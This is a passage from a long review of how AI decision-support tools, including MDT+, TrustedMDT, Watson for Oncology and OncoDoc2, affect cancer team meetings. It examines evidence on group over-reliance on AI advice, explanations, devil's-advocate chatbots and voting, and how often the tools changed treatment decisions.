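But the list could just as easily have strengthened the case against surgery. A patient with severe anaemia, poor fitness and several other illnesses sounds like a poor candidate for an operation. Although every item would have been true, the list would not have shown that the tumour probably caused the anaemia and much of the poor fitness. The team already knew the woman was bleeding, so the list would have helped only if it prompted someone to make that connection.

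A counterfactual explanation might have been more useful. If the screen had shown that she would be in group C with normal haemoglobin, the team would have had a reason to focus on the anaemia. But the obvious response would still have been another transfusion, and transfusions were not keeping up with the bleeding.

The most useful addition might have been a sentence beside the D stating that the estimate assumes surgery and that the model does not estimate her risk without it. This would have addressed the mistake the team was about to make, even though it would not have explained how the model reached its result. AID-SIM-2 did not test any of these additions.

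### Consistency and independence

Clinicians in the study mainly valued the tool because they expected it to make care more consistent. One said that decisions could be completely different depending on who attended the meeting. This was particularly true of prehabilitation, which the teams seldom discussed. The surgeon who saw the patient afterwards usually decided whether to prescribe it, and some surgeons did so far more than others. Several participants thought a colleague who disliked prehabilitation would find it harder to ignore once the whole team had put it in the plan.

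Many surgeons also felt that their own judgement was close to the model's and that their colleagues' was not, though they can't all have been right.

Participants' hopes and fears both came from having a patient's risk group on record. This could make it harder for a surgeon to skip prehabilitation, but also harder to operate on a patient in group D. One participant worried that surgeons would offer too few operations because they "will worry too much". Another expected people to question the model less once they used it every day.

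Others were confident that they would stay in charge. One said they could always do something different from the algorithm, "while knowing that it is a high-risk decision". The label had already changed how it felt to disagree. The first in-house version of the tool made surgeons tick a box to confirm that the final decision was theirs. This settles who is responsible, but it may not comfort a surgeon whose patient dies after they override a D.

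The study provides little support for either the hopes or the fears. If the model made teams more consistent, two teams that saw its risk group for a patient should have agreed with each other more often than two that did not. In the published table, the pairs that saw it chose the same group for 14 of the 24 patients, and the pairs that did not see it agreed on 17. This difference, too, could be due to chance, but the results show no sign of the expected improvement. The clinicians expected the main benefit to be in prehabilitation, but the study did not measure whether that became more consistent.

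There is also no clear sign that the label discouraged surgery. Patient 28 was in group D, and both teams that saw this label kept surgery as an option. Of the two teams that did not see it, one recommended palliative care and the other radiotherapy. The plans for patient 24, also in group D, suggest the opposite. One team that saw the label limited its plan to palliative surgery or transfusions, while the other three teams included a full operation, though one of them would try immunotherapy first. Each team used the model for only 12 patients, too few for a habit of relying on it to form.

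Some participants also hoped that a standard display would take emotion out of the meeting. One called emotion "just noise", and another complained about colleagues who feel sorry for a patient with a holiday home in Provence. That complaint is fair if sympathy leads a surgeon to promise something surgery can't deliver, but the holiday home may also be what the patient hopes to get well for. Mrs Avery's fear of losing her independence could also sound like noise, and a model that predicts only death within a year does not cover it. The teams did not ignore such concerns altogether. For one patient in group D, three of the four teams recommended talking to the patient about risks and wishes before deciding on surgery.

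### Why the ratings look so good

The 24 clinicians who completed the questionnaires were enthusiastic. They rated how likely they would be to use MDT+ with the model every day at a median of 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and two-thirds preferred the combination to either part alone. In the interviews, though, several said the model was the useful part and the display was less necessary.

There are good reasons to discount these ratings. Bräuner and colleagues acknowledge that the people who joined the study and its interviews were generally those most interested in the tool. They also counted any score from 4 to 7 as positive, although 4 is the midpoint of the scale. Ten of the 12 interviewees were surgeons. The paper's first author trained the teams, ran the simulations and conducted the interviews, so participants may have softened their criticism. Ismail Gögenur, a senior researcher on the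 paper, is a founder and shareholder of the company that sells MDT+.

The account of the bleeding patient is more persuasive than the ratings, because the people who reported it had an interest in the product and little reason to exaggerate its weakness.

Bräuner and colleagues call for a randomised trial of MDT+ in real meetings. Veeva's *The AIDPRO CRC trial*, an entry in a trial directory, describes a related trial that compares the risk assessments of a surgeon working alone with those of a surgeon using an AI model. That trial may show whether the model helps direct extra care to the right patients, but it leaves out the team discussion, so it will not test MDT+ in real meetings.

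### Deciding before looking

Breast cancer specialists in the Netherlands had similar worries about dependence, and one suggested a remedy. For *The Facilitators and Barriers of the Implementation of a Clinical Decision Support*, Kočo, Siebers and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 members of breast cancer teams at three hospitals. They included specialist nurses, pathologists and radiologists as well as surgeons and oncologists, so they represent a whole team better than the participants in AID-SIM-2 do. But none had used the system under discussion, and the interviewer instead described an example that could summarise records, match patients to trials and suggest treatments based on guidelines.

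Participants most wanted help finding information. Fourteen mentioned the value of bringing scattered records together in one overview. Thirteen thought treatment suggestions would be especially useful as a final check on the team's advice if the system tailored them fully to the patient. Five worried that clinicians would rely on the system too much, and four worried about what would happen to clinicians' responsibility for the decision. Four did not expect guideline suggestions to affect decisions at all. These are counts of people who raised each point in an open conversation, so others may have agreed without mentioning it.

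A pathologist proposed that the team make its own recommendation first, then look at the system's and discuss the two. If the computer's recommendation always came first, the pathologist said, "after ten times, they'll just agree with the computer." The pathologist had not tried the system, but the prediction is specific enough to test. AID-SIM-2 did not test it, and the paper doesn't report whether teams formed a view before they saw the model's risk group.

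The order might have mattered for the bleeding patient. If the team had first agreed to remove the tumour because it was bleeding, a D would have led them to ask how to prepare her for surgery, which is the question the model was built for.

Some of the Dutch clinicians wanted reasons for the meeting record, and five thought it would help to note the guideline's advice alongside the team's own. A nurse explained that meeting notes were sometimes so brief that anyone who had been absent could not tell why the team had departed from the standard treatment. In this use, the team gives the explanation, and the tool only makes it easier to see where one is needed. A note that the team had decided against surgery because of Mrs Avery's lungs and her wishes would help the next doctor who sees her, whatever the software had recommended.

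### A tool that teams can question

AID-SURG gives a team a letter and a care bundle, while TrustedMDT, a system from the University of Oxford, lets the team ask for reasons during the meeting. According to the university's *Oxford-built multi-agent assistant for cancer care to be piloted* (2025), TrustedMDT works inside Microsoft Teams, and the university planned to test it at Oxford's hospitals.

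TrustedMDT consists of three AI agents. One summarises the patient's records, another works out the stage of the cancer, and the third drafts a treatment recommendation from professional guidelines. Andrew Soltan, the cancer doctor who leads the project, told the University of Oxford that clinicians can add information as they talk and "probe the rationale of recommendations".

This could solve one problem with explanations in short meetings, since the team would need to read the reasons only when it doubted the advice. But it would depend on someone having a doubt and speaking up. In Mrs Avery's case, a question from the oncologist could reveal that the breathing test was old. If the first agent had left the test's date out of its summary, though, the mistake could end up in both the recommendation and the fluently written reasons for it, so the team would still need to check the original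 record.

In the first phase of the evaluation, the researchers compare the system's output on anonymous cases with expert decisions and doctors' preferences. In the second, Oxford clinicians use it in simulated meetings while the researchers study the user experience and how well the system summarises cases, supports discussion and drafts plans. The deployment is simulated, according to the entry in Oxford University Hospitals' study register, *Evaluation and simulated pilot deployment of “TrustedMDT-Copilot”*, although the university's announcement describes a pilot at the hospitals. Microsoft contributed to the computing costs, but the university says the company has no part in designing or running the study.

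*The TrustedMDT multi-agent ai copilot for tumour boards* (Soltan, Patel and Sharma, 2025) outlines the study's methods, but the researchers had published no results by early December 2026. The published descriptions of the second phase don't mention a group that sees the recommendations without being able to question them. Without one, the study can't isolate the effect of the answers. A record of every question would still be informative, particularly if the researchers included some cases with faulty advice and noted whether the answers helped the cancer team notice the faults.

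## How group discussion changes the influence of AI advice

When an AI tool gives a cancer team bad advice, several people have a chance to notice, but colleagues can talk each other into accepting the mistake. Most of the evidence on which outcome is more likely comes from experiments with lay people and students. The only clinicians in these experiments were pathologists, who never spoke to one another. The researchers combined their individual answers afterwards.

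### Groups that followed the AI more often

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 American online workers to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw a short profile of each defendant and the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial tool that several American states have used. The tool gave no reasons. Ninety-three participants decided alone. The rest formed 92 groups of two or three, which discussed each case in an online chat until every member chose the same answer.

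| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Made the correct decision | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed more of the right advice and more of the wrong advice by similar amounts, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The small difference in accuracy could easily be chance. The difference also depends on how accurate the tool is, and it was right in only 57% of the cases the researchers drew on. With a tool that was right 80% of the time, the same behaviour would put groups about seven points ahead.

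The AI appears to have gained influence through the way members used it in discussion. In the chat logs, many groups opened by saying whether they agreed with the AI, and some members cited it to support their own view. Others used it to break a tie. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The rule that everyone had to agree probably encouraged this. The chair of a cancer meeting with eight patients still to discuss has a similar incentive to settle disagreements quickly.

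Discussion sometimes corrected the AI too. In one group, the first speaker thought the case could go either way and mentioned that the tool predicted reoffending. Another member persuaded the others by pointing out that the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups accept the AI's answer when opinions are weak and divided, and reject it when one member is confident that it is wrong. In the bowel cancer simulation, the surgeon who spoke up for the bleeding patient was similarly confident that the AI was wrong.

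### Groups that were misled less

A smaller experiment suggests the opposite. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles and an imitation chatbot. They had written the chatbot's answers in advance, 13 right and six wrong, each with a rationale. Every student first answered each puzzle privately. Some then saw the chatbot's answer and decided alone, while others worked in groups of four.

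Some groups saw the AI's answer and then had two minutes to discuss it. The others talked for one minute, agreed on an answer, then saw the AI's answer and had one more minute to reconsider.

| | Private answers right | Right after discussion, before AI | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that saw the AI first | 57.9% | – | 78.9% |
| Groups that talked first | 50.0% | 57.9% | 75.0% |
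| Individuals with AI | – | – | 69.1% |

The AI alone scored 68.4%. Individuals did about as well, and both kinds of group did somewhat better. Group members were also less likely than individuals to give up a right answer for a wrong one from the AI.

In the groups that talked first, discussion added about eight percentage points. The AI's advice, together with another minute of discussion, then added 17. These results don't support the paper's claim that discussion is the "most powerful booster of human performance".

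The results provide little evidence about which order is better. Groups that saw the AI first finished four points ahead, but they had started eight points ahead and had twice as long to discuss the advice. There were also very few groups. The paper reports six, though its statistics fit seven (three that saw the AI first and four that talked first).

The groups that talked first were misled less often, but they also kept a wrong answer more often when the AI was right. Natali and colleagues suspect that groups become attached to what they have just agreed. If so, a cancer team that settles on a plan before looking at the tool would be less likely to follow its advice, whether good or bad.

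### Why the two experiments disagree

One possible reason is anchoring, the influence of the first opinion or number on later judgements. In the reoffending experiment, the AI's prediction was on the screen before anyone had formed a view, whereas the students had already written down an answer. But anchoring alone can't fully explain the difference, because individuals in the reoffending experiment also saw the prediction first and followed it less than the groups did. Discussion would have to strengthen the effect of anchoring, which the experiment did not test.

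The kind of problem probably matters at least as much. Someone who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, and the group can challenge a specific step in a faulty rationale. People in a chat room can't show each other whether a stranger will reoffend. In a pilot, people without the AI were right only 47.5% of the time, so few members had good grounds for overruling it.

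The experiments also define over-reliance differently, which may explain some of the contradiction. Natali and colleagues counted only cases where people switched from a right answer to a wrong one, while Chiang and colleagues counted every agreement with wrong advice.

The reoffending experiment is the stronger evidence about groups because it had 92 of them, compared with six or seven. But its participants were anonymous strangers who knew little about the subject, whereas members of a cancer team know each other and their field.

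Cancer meetings deal with both kinds of problem. Nobody in the room can prove whether Mrs Avery should have surgery, so that decision resembles the reoffending question. The age of her breathing test is more like a puzzle, because one person can settle it by looking up whether the test is two years old. An explanation is most useful to a group when it turns part of an unprovable question into something a member can check.

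### What explanations do to the conversation

*Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) reports how people used explanations in a discussion. Eight groups and 12 individuals, all without technical knowledge of AI, had to decide whether Austria's employment agency should use an algorithm that scores job-seekers' chances of finding work. They were judging an AI system as a whole, not its advice on one case. They could consult 36 printed sheets, each answering a question about the algorithm's data, workings, use or background. Everyone had these explanations, so the study can't show how the discussions would have gone without them.

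In one group, three of the four members initially supported the algorithm. Then one of them read the sheet showing how it weighted each factor and objected that it favoured men over women and considered caring duties only for women. All three switched to opposing it. The sheet gave the group a specific fact to argue about, which anyone at the table could read.

In another group, the sheets led to a disagreement that no sheet could settle. One member thought facts such as years of schooling were a fair starting point for a score, but another did not believe that any facts about a person were neutral. In the end, a majority voted against the algorithm. Two doctors may likewise agree that a patient's predicted risk of death is 14% but disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

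A third group's discussion went badly. Three of its four members privately opposed the algorithm at the start, but the group unanimously supported it by the end. They had read mainly about the data and paid little attention to the weights. The one supporter argued that even a flawed system was better than a counsellor who dislikes you, another member said that AI was inevitable, and the rest gave in. One explained, "I say 'yes' now too, but not because I've changed my mind". This resembles groupthink, in which members value agreement more than scrutiny. Schmude and colleagues hesitate to call it that, partly because the members were open about their doubts.

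The private ballots recorded disagreement that was missing from the group decisions. In one group, all four members wrote "yes" after the discussion, so only the ballots from before it show how much opposition had disappeared. Across the eight groups, seven of the 31 members wrote down a different decision from the one their group had just made, including three of the five members of another group. Australian doctors reported the same hidden disagreement in their cancer meetings.

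Groups were worse than individuals at getting technical details out of the sheets. Individuals often calculated a fictional job-seeker's exact score, while every group guessed. However, individuals also had five more minutes for this part. One advantage of groups was that they could give a difficult sheet to the member best able to read it.

Members of the two groups made up of job-seekers, the people the algorithm would score, struggled with the sheets and stopped trying. One said, "I'm too stupid for that". An explanation that only some members can follow may lead the others to say less than before.

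### When everyone makes the same mistake

Cancer teams rarely vote, but a vote is a simple way to see what happens when several people rely on the same tool.

Suppose five clinicians choose between two treatments, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

The majority of the five clinicians is right 83.7% of the time, because the others often outvote one person's mistake. Now all five see advice from a tool that is right in 80% of cases. Each clinician is right 85% of the time when the advice is right and 40% when it is wrong. The table also includes two invented explanations. A persuasive one makes clinicians follow all advice more often, while a revealing one only helps them notice when the advice is wrong.

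| | Right when the tool is right | Right when the tool is wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No tool** | | | |
| Each clinician | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Majority | 83.7% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| **Advice alone** | | | |
| Each clinician | 85% | 40% | 76% |
| Majority | 97.3% | 31.7% | 84.2% |
| **Advice with a persuasive explanation** | | | |
| Each clinician | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| Majority | 99.1% | 16.3% | 82.6% |
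| **Advice with a revealing explanation** | | | |
| Each clinician | 85% | 50% | 78% |
| Majority | 97.3% | 50% | 87.9% |

The advice alone raises each clinician's accuracy by six percentage points but the majority's by only half a point. A vote strengthens whichever way most members lean, so it increases both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. If five clinicians were each right 76% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 90.7% of the time. Their shared source of error lowers that figure by more than six points.

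The persuasive explanation makes individual members more accurate but leaves the team slightly less accurate than it was with no tool. It adds only 14 correct decisions per 1,000 patients when the advice is right, because the majority was nearly always right already in those cases, and it loses 31 when the advice is wrong.

Both explanations would score 78% in an experiment on individual clinicians, but their scores differ by more than five points when a team uses them. An explanation that helps clinicians individually may therefore not help them in a meeting.

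The figures are invented, and the model counts votes but leaves out discussion, in which one member who spots the error might persuade the other four. Real colleagues also share training, guidelines and local habits, so their mistakes would not be fully independent even without an AI tool, and 83.7% is too high.

### Keeping disagreement alive

The easiest remedy is for each member to choose a treatment privately before the tool's output appears, so the team has a record of what its members thought without it. Medicine already uses a more elaborate version, the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and may then revise their own. A cancer team has no time for several rounds, but its members can tap one of four options on a phone in seconds.

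Writing down private judgements differs from a Dutch pathologist's proposal that the whole team agree on a plan first. Nobody has to defend a private judgement in front of colleagues, so people may find it easier to change when the tool is right. None of these experiments compared groups that wrote down private judgements with groups that did not, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

There is better evidence for combining private judgements by vote. In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024), Gu, Yang and colleagues asked 32 pathology professionals from ten American centres, including residents and four medical students, to find dividing cells in 48 images of brain tumours. The participants worked first unaided and then, at least three months later, with AI. The researchers drew random sets of three participants and kept only the cells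 that at least two of the three had marked.

| | One person with AI | Majority of three with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Marked cells that really were dividing | 82.4% | 90.2% |
| Dividing cells found | 81.7% | 84.3% |
| Right judgements kept when the AI was wrong | 73.5% | 96.4% |

The last row overstates the benefit of voting. A set of three counted as right at the start only if most of its members had been right unaided, so these cells were probably easier to judge. The first two rows are a fairer test, and they still show a benefit. The vote removed mistakes that only one person had made, but it could not remove a mistake that the AI had led two of the three to share.

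The AI's explanations can only have had a small effect on this, because 14 of the 29 participants who used the AI never opened one, and those who did looked for about four seconds on average.

Treatment decisions are harder to settle by vote than the pathologists' task, where each cell posed a yes-or-no question with a reference answer based partly on a special stain. A cancer team may have four options to choose from, and the specialist nurse may know a fact that should outweigh four other votes.

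A team could instead appoint someone to argue against the tool, or have software do it. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested the software approach with 350 lay people in 120 groups, again using predictions of reoffending. Members made private predictions, saw the AI's prediction and then discussed the case. In some groups, a language model (GPT-3.5, now many generations old) joined the chat to argue against either the AI's prediction or the group's majority. Some versions asked three questions at the start, and others replied throughout.

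Of the four versions of the devil's advocate tested, only the one that argued against the AI's advice throughout improved accuracy, and a p-value of 0.047 is weak evidence when four versions are tested. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice. The researchers had deliberately trained the prediction model on data that left out Black defendants with few past crimes, and the model was right in only 37.5% of those cases. Groups needed the devil's advocate most in these cases, but it did not reliably help. It had access to the model's predictions but not to information about how the model was trained. A devil's advocate might help a cancer team more if it could tell them, for example, that the tool's training data included ten patients with dementia.

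The successful version also made the discussion longer and less pleasant. Members of those groups rated their own performance lowest and their teammates' information as less useful, even though their decisions were the most accurate. When a devil's advocate repeated itself, some participants ignored it. A cancer team with three minutes per patient would probably ignore it too, unless the team used the devil's advocate only in cases where members already disagreed.

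Disagreement can also come from a second AI. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), Tsuchiya and Baba gave 348 Japanese crowd workers advice from one, three or five AIs, each with a written explanation. Each AI was right 70% of the time. Participants decided alone, without group discussion. The table shows what happened with three AIs when a participant's first answer differed from that of the majority of the AIs.

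| Task | Kept a right answer: AIs unanimous | Kept a right answer: one AI dissented | Took right advice: AIs unanimous | Took right advice: one AI dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Predicting reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Predicting a second date | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

When a single AI dissented, people were much more likely to keep a correct answer but much less likely to accept correct advice. Some of this change may reflect the cases rather than the dissent, because the researchers did not assign the splits and AIs are more likely to split on hard cases. Participants were more accurate with three AIs than with one in two of the three tasks, but five AIs did not improve accuracy further. When five AIs split three to two, participants were no more accurate than in their first answers.

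In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) found a similar trade-off when people judged whether film reviews were positive. Always showing a second opinion beside the AI's made people follow less of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, with no clear gain in accuracy. The result was the same whether the second opinion was labelled as a person's or another AI's. Because this kind of dissent reduces reliance on good and bad advice alike, it is useful if a team trusts its tool too much but harmful if the team already ignores good advice.

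Some proposed cancer tools would simulate a panel of several specialists. If the simulated specialists all run on one language model, they can share its errors, and a team could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

The voting example suggests showing the tool to only part of the team, a remedy that none of these experiments tested. If two of the five clinicians saw the advice with the persuasive explanation and three judged unaided, the majority would be right 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.6% if all five saw it and 83.7% if nobody did. The three would have to commit to a view before the other two spoke, which is impossible when the tool is on a shared screen.

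### An argument about Mrs Avery

Suppose the surgeon wants to operate on Mrs Avery and the oncologist prefers chemotherapy and radiotherapy alone. The tool again shows a 14% risk of death after surgery, with poor lung function at the top of its list.

The list could settle the argument wrongly. The chair might remark that the tool's advice matches the oncologist's, and the surgeon might give way without anyone asking when Mrs Avery had her breathing test. The reoffending groups broke ties this way even without an explanation. An explanation would make it easier, because the team could record "poor lung function", which sounds like a medical reason, instead of just citing the tool. The nearest observed case among cancer teams is the bleeding patient, whose risk group came without reasons. It is still only a prediction that an explanation could wrongly settle a dispute in a clinical team.

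The same list could show the two doctors where they disagree. If both accept the 14% figure, the surgeon may think a chance of cure justifies the risk, while the oncologist may think Mrs Avery would not want to take it. The nurse, who knows what Mrs Avery fears most, would then have the most useful information. Lay people had this kind of argument over the Austrian algorithm. The closest clinical example is the Southampton team, which accepted that age had influenced its decisions, but did so in feedback sessions rather than during a dispute about a patient.

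The explanation could also strengthen whoever already has the most influence. A senior surgeon who does half the talking could quote the part that favours surgery and leave out the rest. A junior doctor or nurse could do the same, but only if the chair let them finish. The studies of cancer teams have not recorded either case in a meeting, though individual cancer prescribers have searched explanations for support for what they already believed. In the Austrian study, one member's interpretation of the weights turned a whole group against the algorithm, and Schmude and colleagues ask how the discussion would have gone if that person had argued in favour of it.

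## Whether final treatment decisions change

The most direct evidence that an AI tool can change a cancer team's decisions comes from the Manipal Comprehensive Cancer Center in Bangalore, India. Between 2016 and 2018, its tumour board decided how to treat 1,000 patients. After each decision, the board reviewed the recommendation and supporting evidence from IBM's Watson for Oncology, and could then revise its decision. Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues report in *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases* that the board changed its decision for 136 patients (13.6%).

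### What the 136 changes show

The patients had breast, lung, colon or rectal cancer, which had spread to other organs in 288 of them. Whenever the board changed a decision, the researchers asked why. The board attributed 55% of the changes, or about 75 patients, to recent evidence Watson had provided for a newer treatment. It attributed 30% to an alternative better suited to the patient, and the other 15% to new insight from the patient's genetic and clinical data or from growing clinical experience.

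A strength of this study is that the board committed to its first decision before it saw Watson's answer, so the answer could not have anchored that decision.

Somashekhar and colleagues call the result a 13.6% "incremental advantage" over a team that was already working well. That would be true only if all 136 changes were improvements, and they describe no independent check of whether they were. Suppose 90 of the changes were improvements, 20 made treatment worse, and 26 swapped one reasonable treatment for another. The advantage would then be 70 patients in 1,000, or 7%, and it would be zero if the changes did as much harm as good.

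Some of the changes might also have happened without Watson, because the board considered every case twice. The Manipal study had no comparison group of cases that the board reconsidered without Watson. Team plans also change in ordinary practice. In *Multidisciplinary Team Meeting Proposal and Final Therapeutic Choice in Early Breast Cancer*, a study from Udine in Italy, the final treatment differed from the team's plan for 46 of 291 patients (15.8%) once the oncologist had seen them. That rate isn't a fair baseline for Manipal, because an oncologist who meets a patient learns things that a board rereading a case does not.

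The Watson study also had no group in which the board saw the recommendations without the evidence. Judging by the 55% figure, the evidence may have mattered, but some members may already have known about the newer treatment and needed only to see its name. The three published categories of reason are all favorable to the tool, and none covers a board simply deferring to it. People also don't always know what influenced their decisions, as the Southampton team found when it saw how much age had affected its own.

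The figures for agreement are hard to interpret. Overall concordance was 92%, according to the abstract, but the figures for the four cancers (92% for breast, 89% for lung, 81% for colon and 93% for rectal) average out at about 90%. Somashekhar and colleagues also don't report whether they measured agreement before or after the board reconsidered, which makes a large difference:

- If they measured it before, only 80 plans differed from Watson's, so at least 56 of the 136 changes were to plans that already counted as a match. This is possible, because a match can usually be either a treatment that Watson "recommended" or one it listed "for consideration".
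- If they measured it afterwards, the board may have disagreed with Watson about as many as 216 patients at first and come round to its view on 136 of them, or 63%. That would be a much stronger influence.

Somashekhar and six colleagues all declared that they had no relationships to disclose, although one of them had retired from IBM Research. This doesn't prove bias. The bigger problem is that they published these results as a conference abstract, without the cases, so outside specialists can't judge the changes.

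### Four changes in London

A British study used nearly the same sequence and found almost no effect. In *Augmentation of a multidisciplinary team meeting with a clinical decision support system*, Martin, Ruta and colleagues asked two pairs, each an oncologist and a surgeon, at Guy's Cancer Centre in London to plan treatment for 213 past breast cancer patients. Each pair recorded a plan for each patient, saw Watson's options and could then revise the plan. One pair changed its decision in one case and the other in three, a total of four changes in 426 plans, or under 1%.

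The cases were probably easier than those at Manipal, because the researchers left out patients whose cancer had come back or spread to distant organs. The participants were also specialists in the disease, and the earlier research on individual doctors found that Watson changed far fewer choices by breast specialists than by other oncologists.

Watson reflected American practice, which also gave the London doctors good reason to ignore it. The specific treatments it recommended matched the specialists' eventual consensus in only 70% of cases. In 22 cases they differed over carboplatin, a chemotherapy drug that local doctors used before surgery for one type of breast cancer.

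The explanation may also have made a difference. The Manipal board reviewed Watson's supporting evidence, whereas Martin and colleagues mention showing the pairs only Watson's output and treatment options. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap between 13.6% and 1% to the evidence.

The London pairs did have room to improve. The second pair chose a different specific treatment from the consensus for 18% of patients, or nearly 40 people, yet changed only three decisions because of Watson's advice. The consensus is a weak standard, though, because the same four doctors set it after seeing Watson's options.

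IBM helped pay for data entry, and eight of the paper's authors used to work there. They still concluded that Watson offered "minimal clinical benefit" as support for the pairs. That conclusion is more convincing than a favourable one from the same group would have been.

Martin and colleagues saw more promise in using Watson alone for simple cases. They built a decision tree to identify patients who could skip the meeting. It selected about 40% of patients, and Watson's treatment plans matched the consensus for all of them. However, the researchers tested the tree on the same patients they had used to build it, and they counted known differences between American and British practice as matches without retraining Watson, so the result needs confirming with new patients. Adopting this approach would affect far more decisions than the pairs' four revisions did, because no team would discuss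 the recommendation or the reasons for it.

Watson for Oncology did not become a standard part of cancer meetings. In 2022, IBM sold much of Watson Health, the business behind it, to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Keeping such a tool up to date and adapted to each country is expensive, and Martin and colleagues warned that retraining it for every region might not be commercially viable. Without these updates, its advice can stop matching local practice. Wu and colleagues report that when South Korea began to reimburse newer biological drugs for advanced bowel cancer, Watson kept favouring older chemotherapy, and its agreement with one hospital's team fell from 64.2% to 20.3%.

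### Reminders from a guideline

There is better evidence that the French guideline tool OncoDoc2 changed teams' decisions. Its decision tree uses 69 clinical factors and has 2,305 possible paths, according to *Leveraging Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems with Large Language Models*.

*Supporting multidisciplinary staff meetings for guideline-based breast cancer management* (2007) compares the decisions of the breast cancer team at Tenon hospital in Paris before and after it began using OncoDoc2 routinely. The share of decisions that followed the local guideline rose from 79% to 93%. The team's main fault before using the tool was leaving steps out of the treatment plan, and this became much rarer.

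OncoDoc2 may therefore have worked mostly as a reminder. A team that has forgotten to plan radiotherapy after surgery needs only to see it on a list, not to be persuaded of it. Answering the decision tree's questions may also have made the team more thorough, as the checklist may have done for the British urology team. The study had no comparison hospital, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

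The gain seems to have lasted for a while. *Which breast cancer decisions remain non-compliant with guidelines* covers 1,624 decisions that teams made with OncoDoc2 between 2007 and 2009, and only 8.3% of them departed from the guideline.

Researchers checked 557 decisions from three hospitals in the Paris area and found that teams often used the tool badly. Doctors had entered the patient's details correctly for only 34% of the decisions, made errors in 37%, and not completed the process in 29%.

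In another set of 394 decisions from three hospitals, such errors led OncoDoc2 to propose treatments outside the guideline in about a fifth of cases. The teams must have rejected most of these proposals, because 86.8% of their decisions followed the guideline but only 75.4% followed the tool. They also rejected correct proposals in 8.6% of decisions. Counting only how often teams followed the tool would not have shown whether the proposals they rejected were correct.

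*Impact of multidisciplinary tumor meetings on clinical outcomes*, a review of breast cancer meetings, includes seven studies that used computer tools to help teams follow guidelines or to check whether they did. Compliance rose after teams adopted a tool in two of the studies, but in the other five, teams still departed from the guidelines in some situations. Teams generally followed guidelines less closely for older patients, who may, like Mrs Avery, have good reasons to avoid the standard plan.

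The London tool MATE also seems most useful for catching omissions. Patkar, Acosta and colleagues evaluated it in *Using computerised decision support to improve compliance of cancer multidisciplinary meetings* (2012), and Wu and colleagues give the results for 1,056 patients. MATE's recommendations matched the breast cancer team's decisions in 93.2% of cases, but this figure can't show how many decisions the tool influenced.

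MATE identified 61% more patients who were eligible for a clinical trial than the team did. A team can easily check this kind of suggestion by comparing the trial's entry criteria with the patient's records. But the figure doesn't show how many more patients joined a trial, because an eligible patient may decline or the trial may be full.

Stronger study designs could show how much of these benefits came from the tools. In *Characteristics and impact of interventions to support healthcare providers’ compliance*, Ricci-Cabello, Carvallo-Castañeda and colleagues (2023) found 12 studies of computerised decision support in breast cancer care, 11 of them about OncoDoc2 or its predecessor. They concluded that none of the studies was suitably designed to establish whether the tools worked.

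### Tools that the team never saw

Most studies in this field can't show a change in treatment decisions because the people making those decisions never saw the AI's advice. According to the study descriptions in Wu and colleagues' review, 39 of the 59 studies were retrospective, and only the OncoDoc2 study compared decisions before and after a tool was introduced.

Concordance in the review ranged from 23.2% for Watson in a Korean breast cancer study to 99% for a guideline tool used with German prostate cancer patients. Some of this variation comes from how researchers count matches. In a Korean stomach cancer study, Watson's "recommended" treatments matched the team's choice in 41.5% of cases, or 87.7% when researchers also counted treatments "for consideration".

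In their review, Wu and colleagues credit Watson with a modest improvement in guideline adherence for bowel cancer, but the evidence is weak. Adherence rose from 38.9% to 47.4% in a retrospective study, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). Their table also lists the two periods as before and after the introduction of team meetings, not of Watson.

The review shows that a large body of research on decision support contains very little about the decisions people make with that support. It can't show how rare studies that looked only at behaviour are, because it excluded them.

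### Newer models, same design

Recent studies use much more capable language models than the early versions of ChatGPT in Wu and colleagues' review, but most still test the models against decisions that the models cannot affect. Bertolo, De Bon and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot with an Italian kidney cancer team. *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management* (Dindelegan, Poupel and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 with a Romanian breast cancer team. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a study in Hyderabad, India, in which a team and ChatGPT assessed the same patients separately.

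Researchers presented two other systems at a European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) congress in November 2025. One, from Milan, advises on immunotherapy for advanced lung cancer (The ASCO Post, *AI-Driven Multiagent System for Guiding First-Line Immunotherapy for NSCLC*). The other matches patients with early-stage drug trials (ESMO Daily Reporter, *AI may be key to streamline patient allocation to clinical trials*).

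| Study | Patients | Main result | Did the AI reach the people deciding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertolo and colleagues | 103 | Matched the team in 62.1% of cases | No, these were past cases |
| Dindelegan and colleagues | 86 | Matched 90.8% of 688 separate decisions | No, these were past cases |
| Hyderabad, in ESMO Daily Reporter | 106 | Full match in 54.7%, partial match in 33.0% | No, the team worked in parallel |
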